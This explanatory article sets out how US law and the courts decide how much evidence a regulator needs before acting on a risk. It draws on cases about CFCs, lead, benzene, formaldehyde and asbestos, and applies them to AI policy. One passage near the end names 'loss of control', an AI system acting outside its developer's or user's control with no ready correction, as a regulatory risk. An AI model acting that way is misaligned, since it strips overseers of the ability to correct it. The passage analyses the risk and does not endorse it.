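# Evidentiary thresholds that require documented harm before risks can be regulated

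## What an evidentiary threshold is

An evidentiary threshold is the kind and amount of evidence a government must have before it may act on a risk. Such thresholds apply to industrial chemicals, workplace dust, pesticides and medicines, and since 2024 American legislators have argued over which one should apply to artificial intelligence. Under some thresholds, a regulator need only show that a product might plausibly injure people. The strictest are documented-harm standards, which may be rules or political demands, and they require that the injury has already happened and that someone has recorded it. The difference matters most for harms that would arrive late or all at once, because the strongest evidence of them comes only with the damage.

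### The spray-can case

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. S. Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as propellants in many deodorant and hair spray cans, could thin the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Hoffmann and Klauder explained the mechanism in *Fluorocarbons*, the Food and Drug Administration's environmental impact statement on the gases. CFCs are so unreactive that they survive in the lower air and drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and emerges intact, so it can repeat the reaction.

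Nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, reported that air sampling had confirmed every step in the causal chain except the last two: the splitting of the gases in the stratosphere and substantial destruction of ozone there. For those steps, researchers had only laboratory results.

In August 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, refused an environmental group's petition to ban the sprays because the available information was "insufficient for the Commission to determine the correctness of the hypothesis". The chemical industry argued that CFCs should be treated as safe until someone conclusively proved them harmful. In June, a federal task force had instead held that when a hazard takes decades to show itself, officials should treat its future effects as if they were happening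 now, once they have "reasonable assurance" that the effects will occur. The task force reasoned that by the time anyone can measure such effects, the impact may already be large, and more will follow even if exposure stops.

In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued release at the 1973 rate would eventually remove about 7 percent of the ozone. It expected regulation to prove necessary but advised waiting up to two years for better measurements, since the delay would change ozone depletion by no more than a fraction of a percent. The FDA's commissioner read the same report but decided not to wait. According to Hoffmann and Klauder, he agreed that further studies would help but found an "unreasonable risk" already, given how little benefit people got from nonessential sprays. Train (1976), in *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, argued on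 more practical grounds as head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the agencies had to start at once to finish within the Academy's two years, because rules take so long to write. The CPSC came to agree that November.

The agencies issued their final rules in March 1978. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) justified the ban with findings that the gases "could seriously damage" the ozone layer. According to EarthSky, scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, seven years after the ban.

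Banning CFC sprays was a comparatively easy case for acting early. The CPSC announcement of the proposal estimated that the industry would lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, but consumers stood to save $58 million to $240 million a year because sprays without CFCs were cheaper. The agencies also exempted essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Because there was so little to lose, a prediction of harm was enough to justify the ban, though one of the same quality might well not have been enough to ban refrigerators.

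### Harm, hazard, risk and uncertainty

People use these four words loosely, and much of the argument over thresholds turns on the differences between them.

Harm is damage that has occurred, such as a skin cancer caused by extra ultraviolet light. A hazard is a capacity to do damage, even if none ever occurs. Free chlorine's ability to destroy ozone, which chemists could observe in a laboratory, is an example. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its size. The Academy's forecast of a 7 percent loss of ozone, with the additional cancers that would follow, was a statement of risk.

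Uncertainty is what remains unknown about the risk. The Academy gave a range of 2 to 20 percent around its central figure. It warned, in a passage Hoffmann and Klauder reproduce, that even this range did not allow for faults in the basis of the calculation, such as important chemical reactions that nobody had yet recognized. The warning was sensible. In 1977 a new laboratory measurement of a single reaction rate moved NASA's estimate from 5 to 9 percent to 10.8 to 16.5 percent. Scientists can put error bars only around the unknowns they have identified, and a regulator who must support each finding with evidence will struggle to take the others into account.

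### The four parts of a threshold

Any threshold settles what the regulator must show, how surely, who loses if the evidence falls short, and who checks the result.

Depending on the threshold, a regulator must show past harm, a probable risk or only a possible one. In 1975 nobody could have shown past harm from CFCs. It was easy to show a possible risk, and the serious dispute was over whether the risk was probable.

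The required degree of certainty is a separate matter. The industry wanted conclusive proof, while the task force settled for "reasonable assurance" but also urged great caution about "relatively unsupported hypotheses". Past harm can be uncertain too. Cancer typically appears about twenty years after exposure to its cause, as Schulz pointed out, so a doctor may be sure that a patient is ill but be unable to prove which substance was responsible. A demand for documented harm is therefore often a demand for both an injury and proof of its cause.

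The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient, so shifting it can reverse the outcome of a case even when the evidence stays the same. In August 1975 the burden lay with those who wanted a ban, so the sprays stayed on sale. In October 1976 EPA reversed the burden for pesticide sprays, announcing that it would presume manufacturers should give up CFCs unless they could show the gases were essential to a product's safety and efficacy. Schulz describes a 1975 Senate bill that would have done something similar in court. Once a party had shown a more than negligible "possibility" of harm, the judge would have presumed a threat to public health, and the other side would have had to rebut it.

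A court, the White House or a scientific body may review the agency's evidence, though sometimes no one does. An agency that expects a hostile review has reason to gather more evidence than the law requires, or not to regulate at all.

### How a US agency makes a rule

An agency can regulate only where Congress has given it power to do so by statute. The statute usually lists findings the agency must make before it uses that power. According to USDA's *Rulemaking Process*, officials confirm that the statute covers the rule they have in mind before they draft a proposal.

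If the proposal is "significant", the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews it before publication, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's 2024 guide for small businesses, *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs*. The agency then publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments, often for 60 days. After reading the comments, the agency revises the draft and publishes a final rule with its responses. OMB also reviews significant final rules. Before the rule takes effect, the agency must send it and any cost-benefit analysis to both houses of Congress, under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. The CFC rules went from proposal to final form in about ten months, which is quick.

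Opponents can then sue. Judges normally consider only the record, meaning the studies, comments and explanations the agency relied on when it acted. In 2022 EPA ordered several companies to test whether the chemical 1,1,2-trichloroethane harms bird reproduction. Some of its supporting material reached the companies only after they had sued. In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Henderson (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to count that material, and the court threw out the order. In practice, a threshold applies to the evidence an agency has put on the public record by the day it acts, which may be less than its staff know.

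### The two standards of court review

Courts ordinarily review agency rules under the arbitrary and capricious test, checking that the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation. The Supreme Court requires the agency's action to be "reasonable and reasonably explained", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021). A rule can survive this review even if the data behind it are thin. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), a case about limits on media ownership, the Supreme Court held that agencies have no general duty to conduct or commission their own studies.

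In substantial evidence review, a court checks whether the record contains enough evidence to support the agency's findings. In *Biestek v. Berryhill*, the Supreme Court repeated the classic definition, which requires "more than a mere scintilla" of evidence, and enough that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate. The evidence can fall well short of proof, and need not even show that the finding is more likely right than wrong.

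"Substantial evidence" can mean a stricter test in a particular statute. The main example is the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the 1976 law on industrial chemicals. Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires a court to set aside a TSCA rule restricting a chemical unless substantial evidence in the whole rulemaking record supports it. Henderson's court treats this review as "more searching" than the general substantial-evidence test, citing signs in the legislative history that Congress wanted a stricter one.

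Neither standard lets judges replace an agency's view of the science with their own, whether the agency acts or holds back. Schulz noted that courts in the 1970s deferred to the Labor Department both when it cut workers' exposure to vinyl chloride almost to zero and when it chose to move slowly on asbestos dust.

### Where a threshold can sit

Evidentiary thresholds are most visible in the text of statutes, where a verb can make a large difference. EPA may order tests on a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk. To restrict the chemical under the original TSCA, it needed a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical "presents or will present" such a risk, as quoted in *A Hard Look at A Soft Analysis* (Wecker, 1994). The table orders five phrases by how close each comes to requiring proof of actual injury, and compares them with the evidence on CFCs in 1975 and 1976.

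| Phrase | Where it appears | What it requires | Would the CFC evidence have met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may present" a risk | TSCA, power to order tests | A credible reason to suspect a risk | Almost certainly |
| "will present" a risk | TSCA restrictions, original text | A sound prediction of a future risk | Probably, after the Academy's forecast |
| "presents" a risk | TSCA restrictions, original and current text | A risk that exists now, whether or not anyone is hurt | Disputed: the CPSC refused in 1975 to find such a risk under its own law, then provisionally found one in 1976 |
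| "imminently threatened" harm | Schulz's summary of what courts traditionally required for an injunction | Damage close at hand | Doubtful, since the worst loss lay decades away |
| "has caused" harm | Political argument, more often than statutes | A recorded injury and proof of its cause | No |

A threshold can also come from an interpretation of the statute rather than its wording. TSCA does not specify how strong a suspicion "may present" requires. EPA took it to mean a "more-than-theoretical" basis, and an appeals court accepted that reading in 1988, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, a digest of the ruling. That standard has governed test rules since. White House reviewers can have a comparable effect when they press an agency to quantify a rule's benefits, even where the statute does not require it.

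Statutes rarely use the words "documented harm". Where the standard exists in law, it usually arises from several provisions working together. Suppose that an agency may restrict a product that presents an unreasonable risk. That wording does not limit the agency to past injuries. But if "unreasonable" means that the harm outweighs the cost of regulating, the agency must estimate how many injuries its rule would prevent. It may also have to show that every lighter rule would fail. It bears the burden of proof on both points, and a court will check both against the record. An agency with data on past deaths can at least attempt the estimate, but one with only a sound theory and a laboratory result may be unable to make it and so lose in court, even though no provision explicitly requires that someone be hurt first. Data on past deaths may not be enough either, as when a court struck down most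 of EPA's asbestos ban in 1991.

The last place a threshold can appear is in a legislator's own test for whether to pass a law. The claim that CFCs were innocent until proven guilty worked as such a test, and so does the recent call for "evidence-based" AI policy. This threshold is political, so unlike with a legal one, a legislator need not state it in advance or apply it the same way twice, and no court will set aside a refusal to legislate because the evidence for a bill was strong. It also comes before any legal threshold, because if the bill fails, no agency gets the power to assemble a record. Schulz wrote in 1975 that TSCA, which had often been proposed but never enacted, was unlikely to pass. Congress enacted it the following year, and by May 1977 EPA was using it to propose its part of the ban on CFC sprays.

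## Whether courts require harm to have happened already

In the leading cases since 1975, American judges have generally let agencies act before anyone could show an injury. They have disagreed far more about how well the agency must measure the risk. Judges have seldom said outright that a regulator must wait for injuries, but two did in January 1975, when their three-judge panel set aside EPA's limits on lead in gasoline. They wrote that the "best (and only convincing) proof" of potential harm was what had occurred in the past. The full court withdrew the ruling in March. A different appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, quoted the two judges in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) and then took the opposite view.

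### Danger without proof of injury

Reserve Mining processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of crushed waste rock into Lake Superior every day. Duluth and other towns got their drinking water from the lake. Some of the fibers in the waste were indistinguishable from amosite, a form of asbestos. In studies, workers who inhaled asbestos dust died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate.

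Nobody knew whether swallowing the fibers was also dangerous. The trial judge ordered a study comparing tissue from dead residents of Duluth with tissue from Houston, whose water contained no asbestos fibers. The experts found almost nothing in the Duluth samples that they could trace to Reserve. An expert for the government side calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibers in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four, but he assumed twice the average concentration that the judge found in the water. The company's expert used different assumptions and concluded that people would have to drink far more contaminated water for 60 years to match a worker's exposure.

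The most influential witness was Arnold Brown, a physician the court had appointed. He said that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone would get cancer, but as a doctor he thought a known human carcinogen should not be in drinking water while nobody knew a safe level.

The case depended on a clause of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act that let the government sue over discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The Eighth Circuit held that "endangering" covered potential as well as actual harm. The judges conceded that no one had shown any injury, that harm was not more likely than not, and that they could not forecast a rise in cancer rates. They held that an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" and a reasonable medical concern were enough to show endangerment.

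The weak evidence did affect the remedy. The trial judge had ordered the plant to stop discharging at once, which would have closed it. The appeals court found no imminent danger and gave the company reasonable time to move its dumping to land. A federal court later set a deadline of April 15, 1980, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that studies of Duluth's residents did not confirm a serious threat from the water. But those studies began in 1973, only eighteen years after the plant opened, which is too soon for most asbestos cancers to appear.

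The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Under that provision, EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The dispute went to all nine judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the court upheld the limits by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

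Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts. But people absorbed it from food as well as exhaust fumes, small children also absorbed it from flaking paint, and nobody could trace lead in the blood to its source. J. Skelly Wright, who wrote for the majority, explained why it was so hard to prove that exhaust fumes alone caused injury. Motorists had been emitting lead at then-current levels for only 15 to 20 years, too short a time to show the effects of a lifetime's exposure. Researchers had no unexposed population for comparison, and they could not ethically dose people with lead to get results sooner.

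EPA therefore built its case from several kinds of incomplete evidence. It used 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as its warning level, half the level at which the Public Health Service diagnosed unequivocal poisoning. It calculated how much lead in the air would bring an average adult on an average diet to that level, and found that the air in parts of the largest cities already contained that much. In two clinical experiments, the only studies that accounted for diet, volunteers absorbed close to the amount EPA calculated.

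The manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright replied that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. Ethyl Corporation, one of the manufacturers, then argued that the harm must at least be probable, which Wright also rejected. He reasoned that danger combines probability and severity, so the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". This means an agency may act once the probability of a harm multiplied by its size passes some level, which Wright did not specify, and a harm ten times as bad needs only a tenth of the probability. He said EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", but could rely on trends, projections from imperfect data and suspected relationships between facts.

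Wright drew part of his argument from section 108 of the same act, which let EPA start the process of setting national air quality standards only for a pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health. He read this as requiring proof of actual harm, and thought the requirement sensible because listing a pollutant forced every state to meet the resulting standard whatever the cost. So the Clean Air Act of 1970 contained both a documented-harm standard and a precautionary one, with a few words distinguishing them. In 1977 Congress rewrote section 108 to cover pollution that officials may reasonably anticipate will endanger health.

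The D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA's evidence under the arbitrary and capricious test, asking only whether it gave the decision a rational basis. Judge Wright admitted that the court might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead. EPA turned out to have understated the danger. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now recommends follow-up for children with about 3.5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, less than a tenth of EPA's warning level.

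### The Benzene case and significant risk

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, which lawyers call the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial solvent and an ingredient of gasoline. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards, had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, and the oil industry sued.

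One clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act required OSHA, when regulating a toxic material, to choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer material impairment of health. This was in tension with another clause, which defined any standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". OSHA relied on the first clause. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

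Benzene was known to have killed people, and by 1976 OSHA's research arm considered its link with leukemia "conclusive", but the cases it knew of involved exposures far above 10 ppm. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, suggested a link at 10 ppm or below. Among 594 workers, Dow found three leukemia deaths where 0.2 were expected, and the three men had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 ppm. But they had probably also worked with other carcinogens, and Dow found no leukemia among workers with much heavier exposure. Dow's researchers declined to treat the result as proof.

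OSHA said it could not construct a dose-response curve, a graph of how the number of illnesses changes with exposure. An industry witness offered one, which implied that the new limit would prevent at most one death from leukemia and one from another cancer every six years. OSHA rejected this curve and did not replace it, saying only that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable". OSHA estimated that employers would need to invest about $266 million in new equipment and that about 35,000 workers would benefit. In the part of the refining industry that made benzene, the cost was $82,000 per worker protected.

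Justice John Paul Stevens announced the judgment against OSHA. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. So before issuing a standard, OSHA had to find that the workplace posed a significant risk that the standard would reduce, and it bore the burden of proof. OSHA had no power to presume danger until industry proved safety, as EPA had done with pesticide sprays in 1976. Stevens doubted that Congress would have given an agency such "unprecedented power over American industry" without clearly saying so.

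He then explained that OSHA had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not presented a significant risk. It did not have to show that injury was likely. For example, OSHA could act if the evidence made it 51 percent likely that such exposure kills one worker in a thousand, even though any particular worker would almost certainly come to no harm.

Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapor will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left the agency to judge risks between those figures, which differ by a factor of a million. He wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket"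 and that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty or have to wait for deaths. It could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

Those assurances came from a badly divided court. Stevens had three other votes for the significant-risk requirement but only two for his account of the proof. Justice Lewis Powell also wanted OSHA to show that the rule's costs were reasonable in relation to its benefits. Justice William Rehnquist voted against the rule because he thought Congress had left a legislative choice to OSHA without guidance. The future justice Antonin Scalia complained in *A Note on the Benzene Case* that the "three-one-one-four split" had settled no legal question beyond the validity of the benzene rule.

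Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the significant-risk requirement had no basis in the statute. He thought OSHA had been honest in saying that the rule would save lives but that nobody could estimate how many, even roughly, without assumptions that many doctors would find absurd. He argued that demanding a number anyway made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. The objection is strong, and Stevens's best answer is that OSHA had not really tried to measure the risk, since its policy treated any evidence about the size of the risk at 10 ppm as irrelevant. But that answer works only for risks that an agency could measure if it tried.

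OSHA first tried to limit benzene to 1 ppm in 1978. In 1987 it issued the same limit again, this time with an estimate of the leukemia deaths it would prevent, and that limit remains in force.

### A number that was not good enough

A court overturned the Consumer Product Safety Commission's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam even though the Commission had done what OSHA had not. Between 1976 and 1980, builders put the foam into more than 500,000 American homes, according to the Commission. Installers mixed it on site and pumped it into the walls, where it gave off formaldehyde gas for months or years. The Commission banned the foam from homes and schools in 1982, on the grounds that it caused cancer and irritation. The Fifth Circuit threw out the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Commission had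 to find an "unreasonable risk of injury" and support the finding with substantial evidence.

To assess the cancer risk, the Commission had measurements from 1,164 insulated homes and a laboratory study in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing formaldehyde at an average of 14.3 ppm. The homes averaged 0.08 ppm over nine years, less than a hundredth of the rats' exposure. The Commission used a computer model called Global 79 to extrapolate from the rats to people at the lower level. It estimated an added cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million for someone who spent sixteen hours a day in such a home for nine years.

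The court accepted that the foam probably raised formaldehyde levels and that the rat study was valid for some purposes, but it objected to using either one for an exact prediction. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required," the judges wrote. Of the 1,164 measurements, 827 came from homes whose occupants had complained, so the average was probably too high for a typical home, and the Commission had never tested a random sample. The rat study was small enough that twenty more or fewer tumors would have changed the estimate drastically. Some of the rats' exposures had also been far above the average, once reaching a nearly lethal 32.4 ppm.

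The industry relied on eleven studies covering about 10,000 people who worked with formaldehyde, none of which found a significant excess of cancer. The judges saw that this proved little. At a risk of 51 in a million, the expected number of cancer cases among 10,000 people is about half a case, which no study of that size could detect. So the court had good reason to think that neither side's evidence settled the matter, and the Commission lost because it bore the burden of proof.

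The Commission did have documented harm from irritation. It had investigated 350 homes where people reported burning eyes, coughs, headaches and trouble breathing. By its account, numerous families had moved out and a few people had gone to the hospital. The judges agreed that the complaints identified "a real problem". But the complaints did not show how likely the symptoms were, so the Commission could not weigh them against the cost of a ban. A scientific committee had estimated that somewhat less than 20 percent of healthy adults might react at 0.25 ppm. The court said this figure was worth "exactly nothing", because most insulated homes had much lower levels and the committee had not said how bad the reactions would be.

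The CPSC asked the court to rehear the case, alleging significant factual and legal errors, but the ban was never reinstated. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen, largely because of cancers among industrial workers. This confirmed the Commission's view that the gas can cause cancer, but not its estimate of how many people would get cancer from the insulation in their walls.

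*Gulf South* is hard to reconcile with *Ethyl* on the science alone. Wright had allowed EPA to add up many inconclusive studies, whereas the Fifth Circuit examined the Commission's two main sources of data separately and found each inadequate. Much of the difference came from the statutes. "Unreasonable risk" requires a comparison with costs, which "endanger" does not, and the judges in *Gulf South* understood substantial evidence review as an instruction from Congress to examine the evidence more closely. The same court struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban eight years later. *Gulf South* and the Benzene case together leave an agency with poor data in a difficult position, because OSHA lost for refusing to estimate the risk and the Commission lost for estimating it too exactly.

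### Predictions at the frontier of science

Two months after the *Gulf South* ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result, siding with the regulator, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear power plants and must by law consider their environmental effects, including those of the waste. No permanent store for the most dangerous waste existed, but the Commission told its licensing boards to assume that the waste would release nothing into the environment once buried.

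The appeals court in Washington had struck the assumption down. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) reports that Judge David Bazelon of that court faulted the Commission for not letting the boards consider the uncertainties. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainties and judged them too small to change any single licensing decision. It had also deliberately overestimated some other releases, which left a margin for error. She wrote that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

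This ruling is in part a precedent for regulating under uncertainty, and scholars and lawyers often cite it as the leading one. But the court upheld a prediction that no harm would occur, and it did so under the arbitrary and capricious test. The ruling does not relieve an agency of a statutory duty to find a significant or unreasonable risk before it acts.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

From 1984 to 2024, courts also had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, under a doctrine named after the case *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine on June 28, 2024, and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024).

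The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* did not change how courts review evidence. It contrasts questions of law with "agency policymaking and factfinding", for which the Administrative Procedure Act still requires deference. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) concludes that an agency's legal determinations are therefore generally easier to challenge than its factual ones.

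Whether "will endanger" requires actual injury is a question of law. The judges in *Ethyl* gave EPA's answer "great deference", but under *Loper Bright* they would have to decide for themselves. They might well reach the same answer, since Wright also relied on the ordinary meaning of "endanger", though four of his colleagues disagreed. Whether lead from exhausts in fact endangers city children is a question of evidence, on which courts still defer to EPA. The justices in *Loper Bright* also accepted that Congress may deliberately give an agency discretion, and they cited *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case about power plants, for the flexibility in words such as "appropriate".

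Decisions since then fit this division. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), on the environmental study for a Utah railway, the Supreme Court repeated O'Connor's words about being "most deferential" and applied them to an agency's predictions and scientific judgments. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2025 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2025), a supplement for law students, pairs two other recent rulings under arbitrary and capricious review. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the justices unanimously rejected a lower court's finding that the Food and Drug Administration had unfairly changed the evidence it wanted from sellers of flavored vaping liquids. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Court suspended an air pollution rule because EPA had probably failed to explain whether its reasoning still held if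 some states dropped out, an obvious objection that the agency had to answer even though courts defer to it on the facts.

*Loper Bright* therefore makes a legislature's choice of words more important. An agency that wants to treat an unprecedented danger as an "unreasonable risk" can no longer count on judges to accept its reading just because the phrase is vague.

### A risk with no dose-response data

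None of these courts required an agency to document deaths before it could act. The judges in the Benzene case and *Gulf South* did want a numerical estimate of the risk, which for a chemical usually comes from dose-response data. Some dangers have no dose, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user and nobody can readily correct it. There is no heavily exposed population to study, so regulators have no data from which to estimate the risk at lower exposures.

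*Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl* would help a regulator less than their language suggests if the risk had not yet hurt anyone. By the time those cases reached court, asbestos had already killed factory workers and lead had already poisoned children. The judges allowed the effects of small doses to be inferred from those of large ones, and did not have to decide whether a good theory would be enough if nobody had ever been hurt. Wright's formula covers such a risk, since a sufficiently terrible harm can make up for a low probability. But the agency would still need some rational basis for thinking the probability was more than negligible, such as experiments that reproduce the early steps of the mechanism, as in the case against CFCs.

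The significant-risk test is harder to meet. Imagine an accident that would kill a million people in a country of 340 million, and suppose that an agency puts its probability at one in a thousand per year. Each resident's annual risk of dying in it is then

0.001 × (1,000,000 ÷ 340,000,000) ≈ 3 in a million,

or about one in 7,600 over a working life of 45 years. That falls between Stevens's two examples, and an agency could reasonably call it significant. If the annual probability were one in 100,000 instead, the lifetime figure would be one in 760,000, and the case would be much weaker. Everything depends on the first number, and for an event without precedent that number is somebody's judgment. The arithmetic also treats a million deaths in one day as no worse than the same number scattered over decades, which few people would accept.

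Stevens's allowance for cautious assumptions might let an agency use the estimates of reputable experts, but a court that followed *Gulf South* would probably not accept them. The *Gulf South* court found that "up to 51 in a million" gave it no basis for review, and experts' estimates of unprecedented events also tend to range from near zero to a frighteningly high figure. The court did say that predicting the likelihood "at least in general terms" would be enough, so an agency might fare better if it gave up some precision to make a claim it could defend.

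Congress can avoid the problem by writing a restriction directly into a statute. Courts ordinarily uphold such a restriction if they can conceive of any rational basis for it, and Congress does not have to compile a record or estimate a probability.

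## The least-burdensome requirement and the failed asbestos ban

In the Benzene case and *Gulf South*, the judges wanted to know how large the risk was. Some statutes add a least-burdensome requirement, which means the regulator must choose the lightest rule that gives adequate protection and show that lighter ones would fail. Section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act had this requirement from 1976 to 2016, and it was one of the main reasons EPA lost its ban on asbestos, which had been killing American workers for decades.

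### The wording of section 6

Section 6 covered chemicals already on sale. EPA could act if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that a chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". It then had to impose one or more remedies from a list, but only "to the extent necessary to protect adequately against such risk" and "using the least burdensome requirements". Congress did not define an unreasonable risk, but it told EPA to consider the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and the economic consequences of a rule.

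The list of remedies ran in this order:

1. Ban the chemical, or cap the total amount that companies make or sell.
2. Ban or cap it for a particular use, or above a set concentration.
3. Require warnings and instructions, such as labels.
4. Require manufacturers to keep records and to monitor or run tests.
5. Prohibit or regulate any method of commercial use.
6. Prohibit or regulate any method of disposal.
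7. Require manufacturers to notify distributors, users and the public of the risk, and to replace or buy back the product.

The section did not describe its list of remedies as a ranking, but the Fifth Circuit judges who ended the asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) thought it "plain from the order" that the remedies ran from most to least burdensome. That is hard to accept for the whole list, since it would make buying back every item sold less burdensome than printing a warning label. The judges had better evidence in a remark by Senator Cannon, who sponsored the least-burdensome phrase. He said Congress did not want EPA to impose one control if others were effective and less burdensome on industry. His remark supports a duty to prefer less burdensome remedies, and everyone agreed that a total ban was the most burdensome.

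The Consumer Product Safety Act has contained nearly the same phrase since 1981. Before issuing a safety rule, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must find that the rule imposes the least burdensome requirement that prevents or adequately reduces the risk of injury. Federal AI policy more recently adopted the looser phrase "minimally burdensome".

### Showing that a lighter remedy would fail

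Judge Jerry Smith's asbestos opinion required EPA to choose an acceptable level of risk, above zero, before banning a substance. EPA then had to work out the costs and benefits of each remedy in turn, starting with the least burdensome, and stop at the first one that reduced the risk to that level.

Call the acceptable risk R₀, and let R(x) be the risk that would remain under remedy x. To defend a ban, the agency must show that

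R(x) > R₀ for every remedy x lighter than a ban.

The agency cannot ban a product if any lighter remedy would work. It has to consider the lighter remedies separately for each product, because a warning label might protect people who install gaskets but not people who live near a factory. Even if none would work, the agency must still show that the ban is worth its cost, since the risk has to be "unreasonable".

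Records of past injuries show only how dangerous a product is under the rules already in force. To forecast the risk under a rule it has not tried, the agency needs to know how far exposure would fall, how many people would obey the rule, and how illness changes with exposure.

### The 1989 asbestos rule

In *Unreasonable Risk*, a history based partly on internal EPA documents, Rothschild (2023) reports that EPA officials saw asbestos as a "test case" for section 6. Evidence of extra cancers among American asbestos workers had begun to emerge in the 1930s. By the 1960s scientists widely agreed that asbestos causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and cancers including mesothelioma, which attacks the lining of the lungs. Low estimates put the American death toll over the twentieth century at about 300,000.

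EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule on asbestos. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, whatever the type or size of the fiber. It proposed several versions of a ban in 1986, then spent two more years updating its data and taking comments. By the end, the record was 45,000 pages long.

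EPA's final rule, *Asbestos* (1989), banned the manufacture, import, processing and sale of asbestos in almost all products in three stages. The first, in 1990, covered flooring, roofing felt, clothing and all new uses. The second, in 1993, covered most brakes and other friction products. The third, in 1996, covered the remaining car parts and building materials such as cement pipe and shingles. EPA exempted a few uses that had no good substitute, including rocket engines.

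EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That works out to between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life.

Rothschild found that science and economics did not account for most of the ten years this took, though people often cite the delay as a sign of how much proof the Act demanded. After heavy lobbying by the asbestos industry, White House reviewers at OMB blocked the ban and made EPA refer asbestos to OSHA, on the theory that EPA should use TSCA only where no other agency could act. The Act's trial-like hearings took up more time.

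### Where the ban failed

Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit set aside most of the rule, applying TSCA's stricter form of substantial evidence review.

Smith nevertheless accepted most of EPA's science. He refused to reconsider its decision to treat every type of asbestos as equally dangerous, or its view that long and short fibers posed similar risks. He also approved of the agency's use of TSCA to deal with asbestos in many industries at once.

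Smith's main objection was that EPA had compared only two situations, one with no new regulation under TSCA and one with no asbestos manufacture at all. The five options it considered were all bans that differed only in their dates. EPA had rejected labels and stricter workplace rules, arguing that some risk would remain at any level of exposure and that no other agency could protect people at every stage from mining to disposal. But it had not calculated how many lives these measures would save, or at what cost. Smith pointed out that if an agency only had to show that a ban would make the world safer, it could ban nearly anything.

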